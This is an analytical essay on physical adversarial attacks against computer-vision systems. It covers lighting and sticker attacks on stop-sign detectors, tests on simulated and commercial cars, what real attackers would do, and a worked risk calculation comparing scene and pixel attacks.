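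Voting across frames helps less when errors are correlated from frame to frame. Suppose a lighting attack fools a network in 14% of frames, and a car takes the majority vote over 11 frames. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.2% of the time. If the attack instead fools the network in every frame for 14% of objects and in no frame for the rest, the vote is wrong 14% of the time, no better than using a single frame. Real errors probably fall between these extremes. The simulated lights that fooled a classifier from 64% of views suggest that lighting errors can persist as the camera moves.

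### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In a post on the robotics site Robohub, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, researchers reported that the object detector YOLO missed a stop sign with their stickers on it in almost every frame of a video, and warned that a real car might crash. Whether a car would crash depends on the rest of its driving system, because it can misread many frames and still stop.

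Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in a simulator in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They filmed printed signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. In the simulator, detections then failed at random to match those measurements. The simulated car also had a tracker, which keeps a sign on record through short gaps in detection, and software for planning and braking.

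Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks fooled the detector in 5% to 71% of cases. None made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph in conditions where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. The attacks worked best from far away, where missing the sign does little harm. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres one of the attacked signs was still detected in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker.

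Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = L × f / D

where f is the focal length of the lens. At constant speed, the number of frames the camera records near each size is proportional to 1/s². A sign 25 pixels wide therefore counts four times as much as one 50 pixels wide, whereas earlier attackers had given all sizes equal weight. The new attacks also ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

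The table shows the effect. A dash marks a speed the team left out because the car did not always stop even for the ordinary sign.

| Detector | Detector fooled, before | Detector fooled, after | Stop signs run at 25 mph, after | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

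Before the redesign, every entry in the last three columns was zero. Against YOLOv5, raising the detector's failure rate by 21 percentage points took the car from always stopping at 35 mph to never stopping. (The 10% at 25 mph needed an extra penalty that smooths the pattern.) So the success rate against a detector is a poor guide to harm. An attack with a 71% success rate caused no violations, while one with a 62% rate caused a violation in every run at 35 mph.

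The zero results also depend on the car's settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues tried six combinations of tracker and braking force at 35 mph. On average, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 98%. An existing adversarial T-shirt already led to collisions with pedestrians in 47% of simulated runs, and an improved version raised that to 82%.

The simulator dropped detections at random, a simplification that may have made the car look safer than it is. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses probably come several in a row, and enough consecutive misses make the tracker delete the sign.

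### Tests on cars that people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on four production car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the stickers to fool publicly available detectors, since the cars' own software is secret, and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They made each of three attacks on two detectors and tried each version on five combinations of car and sign, for a total of 30 tests of three runs each.

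In 28 of the 30 tests, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, the attacks hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

The team found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still had it on record a minute after the researchers had taken it away. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work in every stretch of the approach, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If the approach has m stretches, and hᵢ and aᵢ are the chances of hiding a sign or faking one in stretch i, then

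chance of hiding a sign = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to outdoor measurements of one earlier method on six detectors it hadn't targeted. They estimated a success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

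Memory can't fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory also read every attacked stop sign correctly, and the car that two attacks fooled has memory. The stickers may have suited only that car's detector.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), from another team, reported more success. Its printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. This is consistent with the newer results, in which two attacks also worked every time on one car. But success on a single car shows little about other models.

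These tests support the view that attacks meant to hide a stop sign are a smaller threat than success rates on single pictures suggest. They support it much less for attacks that use fake signs. All the attacks used printed patterns, so it is still unknown how a production car would respond to adversarial lighting.

### The case for a larger threat

Zeng and colleagues found that scene attacks succeed less often than pixel attacks, but they write that scene attacks "arguably pose a more serious concern" because such attacks show that easy changes to real objects and scenes could make a network fail. An attacker could move a lamp, for example, without access to the camera's software.

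Liu, Tao and colleagues add that defences built around pixel limits protect mainly against unrealistic images. A relit scene can still look natural, so a guard watching the camera feed may have no reason to suspect an attack.

A scene attack can also last. An attacker in the camera feed has to alter every new frame, but a moved lamp affects every picture from every camera in the room until somebody moves it back. Lighting may also cause errors without an attacker, since even virtual lights with random settings caused many errors in one of the relighting studies.

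The weakest part of this argument is the claim that such attacks are easy. One successful attack in the 2019 comparison turned a cap by about half a degree, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a finely controlled robot could make such changes "in theory". Few attackers have such a robot, and a knock against the table would undo the change. Neither team measured the trade-off between how precise a change must be and how likely the failure is. A failure that needs half-degree precision is hard to cause deliberately and will seldom happen by chance, but both become more likely if it tolerates a few degrees of error.

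### What real attackers would do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an altered input that people couldn't tell from the original. They found no compelling example. A subtle change may give attackers deniability or more time before discovery, but attackers who can't manage that can usually make an obvious change instead.

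The documented attacks are crude. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past copyright filters by cropping the video or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the lower quality. Spammers design image advertisements from scratch to evade filters. These attackers start from any picture they choose, whereas in most research papers the attacker is given a random one.

Liu, Tao and colleagues point out that this undermines the case for worrying about invisible pixel changes. It also undermines the case for worrying about scene attacks, almost as much. Gilmer and colleagues observe that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works from every angle and in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning, and high winds already knock signs down. They expect an impostor at a checkpoint with a human guard to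 prefer a good prosthetic mask to adversarial glasses, because the mask also fools the guard.

An attacker therefore has reason to use an adversarial lamp only where people would notice and fix a cruder attack, such as removing a stop sign. A missing sign might bring a repair crew within a day, but an oddly placed floodlight could stay for months.

Errors also occur without an attacker. A Carnegie Mellon professor documented his Tesla reading a highway junction sign as a 105 mph speed limit, according to Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See*. This is a single anecdote, and nothing in it suggests that lighting was the cause. Gilmer and colleagues note that self-driving cars also have to cope with missing signs and with pedestrians who wear pictures of signs on their shirts. A car that handles those cases safely would also be less exposed to adversarial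 signs, however the attacker made them.

### A hypothetical risk calculation

A simple formula puts the two cases on the same scale:

risk = chance that someone can mount the attack × success rate × chance that it goes unnoticed × harm

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, a camera that sorts goods in a warehouse might face a pixel attack that succeeds 100% of the time or a lighting attack that succeeds 14% of the time. Those two rates come from the 2019 comparison on ResNet-34, and all the other numbers here are invented.

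If both attacks go unnoticed equally often and do the same harm, lighting is the greater risk once

chance of reaching the lamp > chance of reaching the image feed / 0.14

The lighting attack is therefore the larger risk only if an attacker is more than about seven times as likely to reach the lamp as to get into the feed. If the chance of getting into the feed is 1%, the chance of reaching the lamp has to be above 7.1%. If the chance of getting into the feed is above 14%, the lighting attack is the smaller risk even when the attacker is certain to reach the lamp.

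The next table gives the break-even chance of reaching the lamp under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Feed access 1% | Feed access 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks equally likely to go unnoticed | 7.1% | 36% |
| Staff notice half of the lighting attacks and no pixel attacks | 14% | 71% |
| Security software catches half of the pixel attacks, nobody notices the lamp | 3.6% | 18% |
| As in the first row, but lighting succeeds only 6% of the time | 17% | 83% |

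All the values in the first column seem easy to reach when the target is a lamp in a public street and the camera feed is well protected, but they may not be in a locked warehouse with careless computer security.

Persistence can matter more than any of these assumptions. If the lamp causes 20 sorting errors before somebody moves it, and the pixel attack causes one, the lamp does 20 times as much harm, and the break-even value in the top left cell drops from 7.1% to about 0.4%. A pixel attacker who kept access to the camera feed just as long would cancel this advantage.

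The calculation overstates the risk that both attacks add because it leaves out simpler alternatives. Someone who controls the feed can replace the whole picture, and someone who controls the lamp can switch it off. The adversarial attacks add risk only to the extent that these simpler ones would fail or attract attention. Both success rates also come from simulations in which the attacker has the model's weights.

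### Why an average success rate misleads

The 14% in this calculation is an average over 233 pictures on which the classifier was confident. An attacker doesn't have to pick a target at random. If the warehouse holds 10 suitable objects, and the attack has an independent 14% chance on each, the chance that it works on at least one is

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

If attacks on different objects succeed independently 14% of the time, an attacker who tries 20 objects has a 95% chance that at least one will work. An attacker who can rehearse on copies of the objects and the model will know in advance which object to use, so real attacks could succeed far more often than 14% of the time. This works only if the attacker will accept any wrong label. An attacker who needs a particular object to be misread is limited to the success rate for that object.

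The commercial car tests show the same thing with measured results. Averaged over all 30 tests, the stickers worked 6.67% of the time. But someone who owned the vulnerable model and tried all six stickers on its stop-sign detection would have found two that worked in every run. That attacker would care about the 100% success rate of those two stickers and the number of such cars on the road.

More generally, Gilmer and colleagues point out that the standard measure of robustness uses the worst change found for each starting picture, but averages the results over randomly drawn pictures. It therefore gives no guarantee about the picture an attacker would choose.

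Accidents need a different number again, because nobody is searching for the worst case. What counts is how often each condition occurs:

accident rate = Σ (share of time in condition c × failure rate in condition c)

Suppose low sun strikes a road sign at a certain angle for 10 minutes a day on 20 days a year, and half of the cars that pass in those minutes misread it. If 1,000 cars pass per day, evenly spread, about 69 of the year's 365,000 will misread the sign, or 0.02%. A test on random drives would rarely include a failure. An attacker who knows about the angle can wait for those 10 minutes, or imitate the sun with a floodlight, and succeed against about half of the cars that pass.

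So a weakness can be a negligible source of accidents and still be serious if an attacker exploits it. Conversely, a mild haze that raises the error rate by one percentage point on 100 days a year would cause about 1,000 extra misreadings at this sign, even though an attacker would have little reason to use it.

### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement concerns quantities that researchers could measure but mostly haven't.

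| Open question | Measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the scene easier to reach than the image feed? | Hire testers to attempt both at the same sites, and count how often each succeeds |
| Do lighting errors last from frame to frame? | Drive past objects under adversarial and ordinary lamps, and record the length of each run of errors and whether the car reacts wrongly |
| Does the change look innocent? | Mix altered scenes into a guard's normal work without warning, and count the reports |
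| How precisely must the attacker set the scene? | Move the lamp or object away from the successful setting in small steps until the label recovers |
| How often do bad conditions arise by themselves? | Record the light at real sites for a year, and run the classifier on the recordings |
| Does the adversarial version beat a crude one? | Compare it with a covered sign or a lamp switched off, including how long each stays in place |

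The precision test would be the easiest to run. It needs only a renderer and the attacks that researchers have already found, and it would also help answer two of the other questions. If a lighting attack still works after the lamp moves 20 centimetres, an ordinary person with a tripod could reproduce it, and sunlight or a passing headlamp is more likely to produce a similar effect by chance. If moving the lamp a millimetre restores the correct label, the attack probably matters only in simulation.
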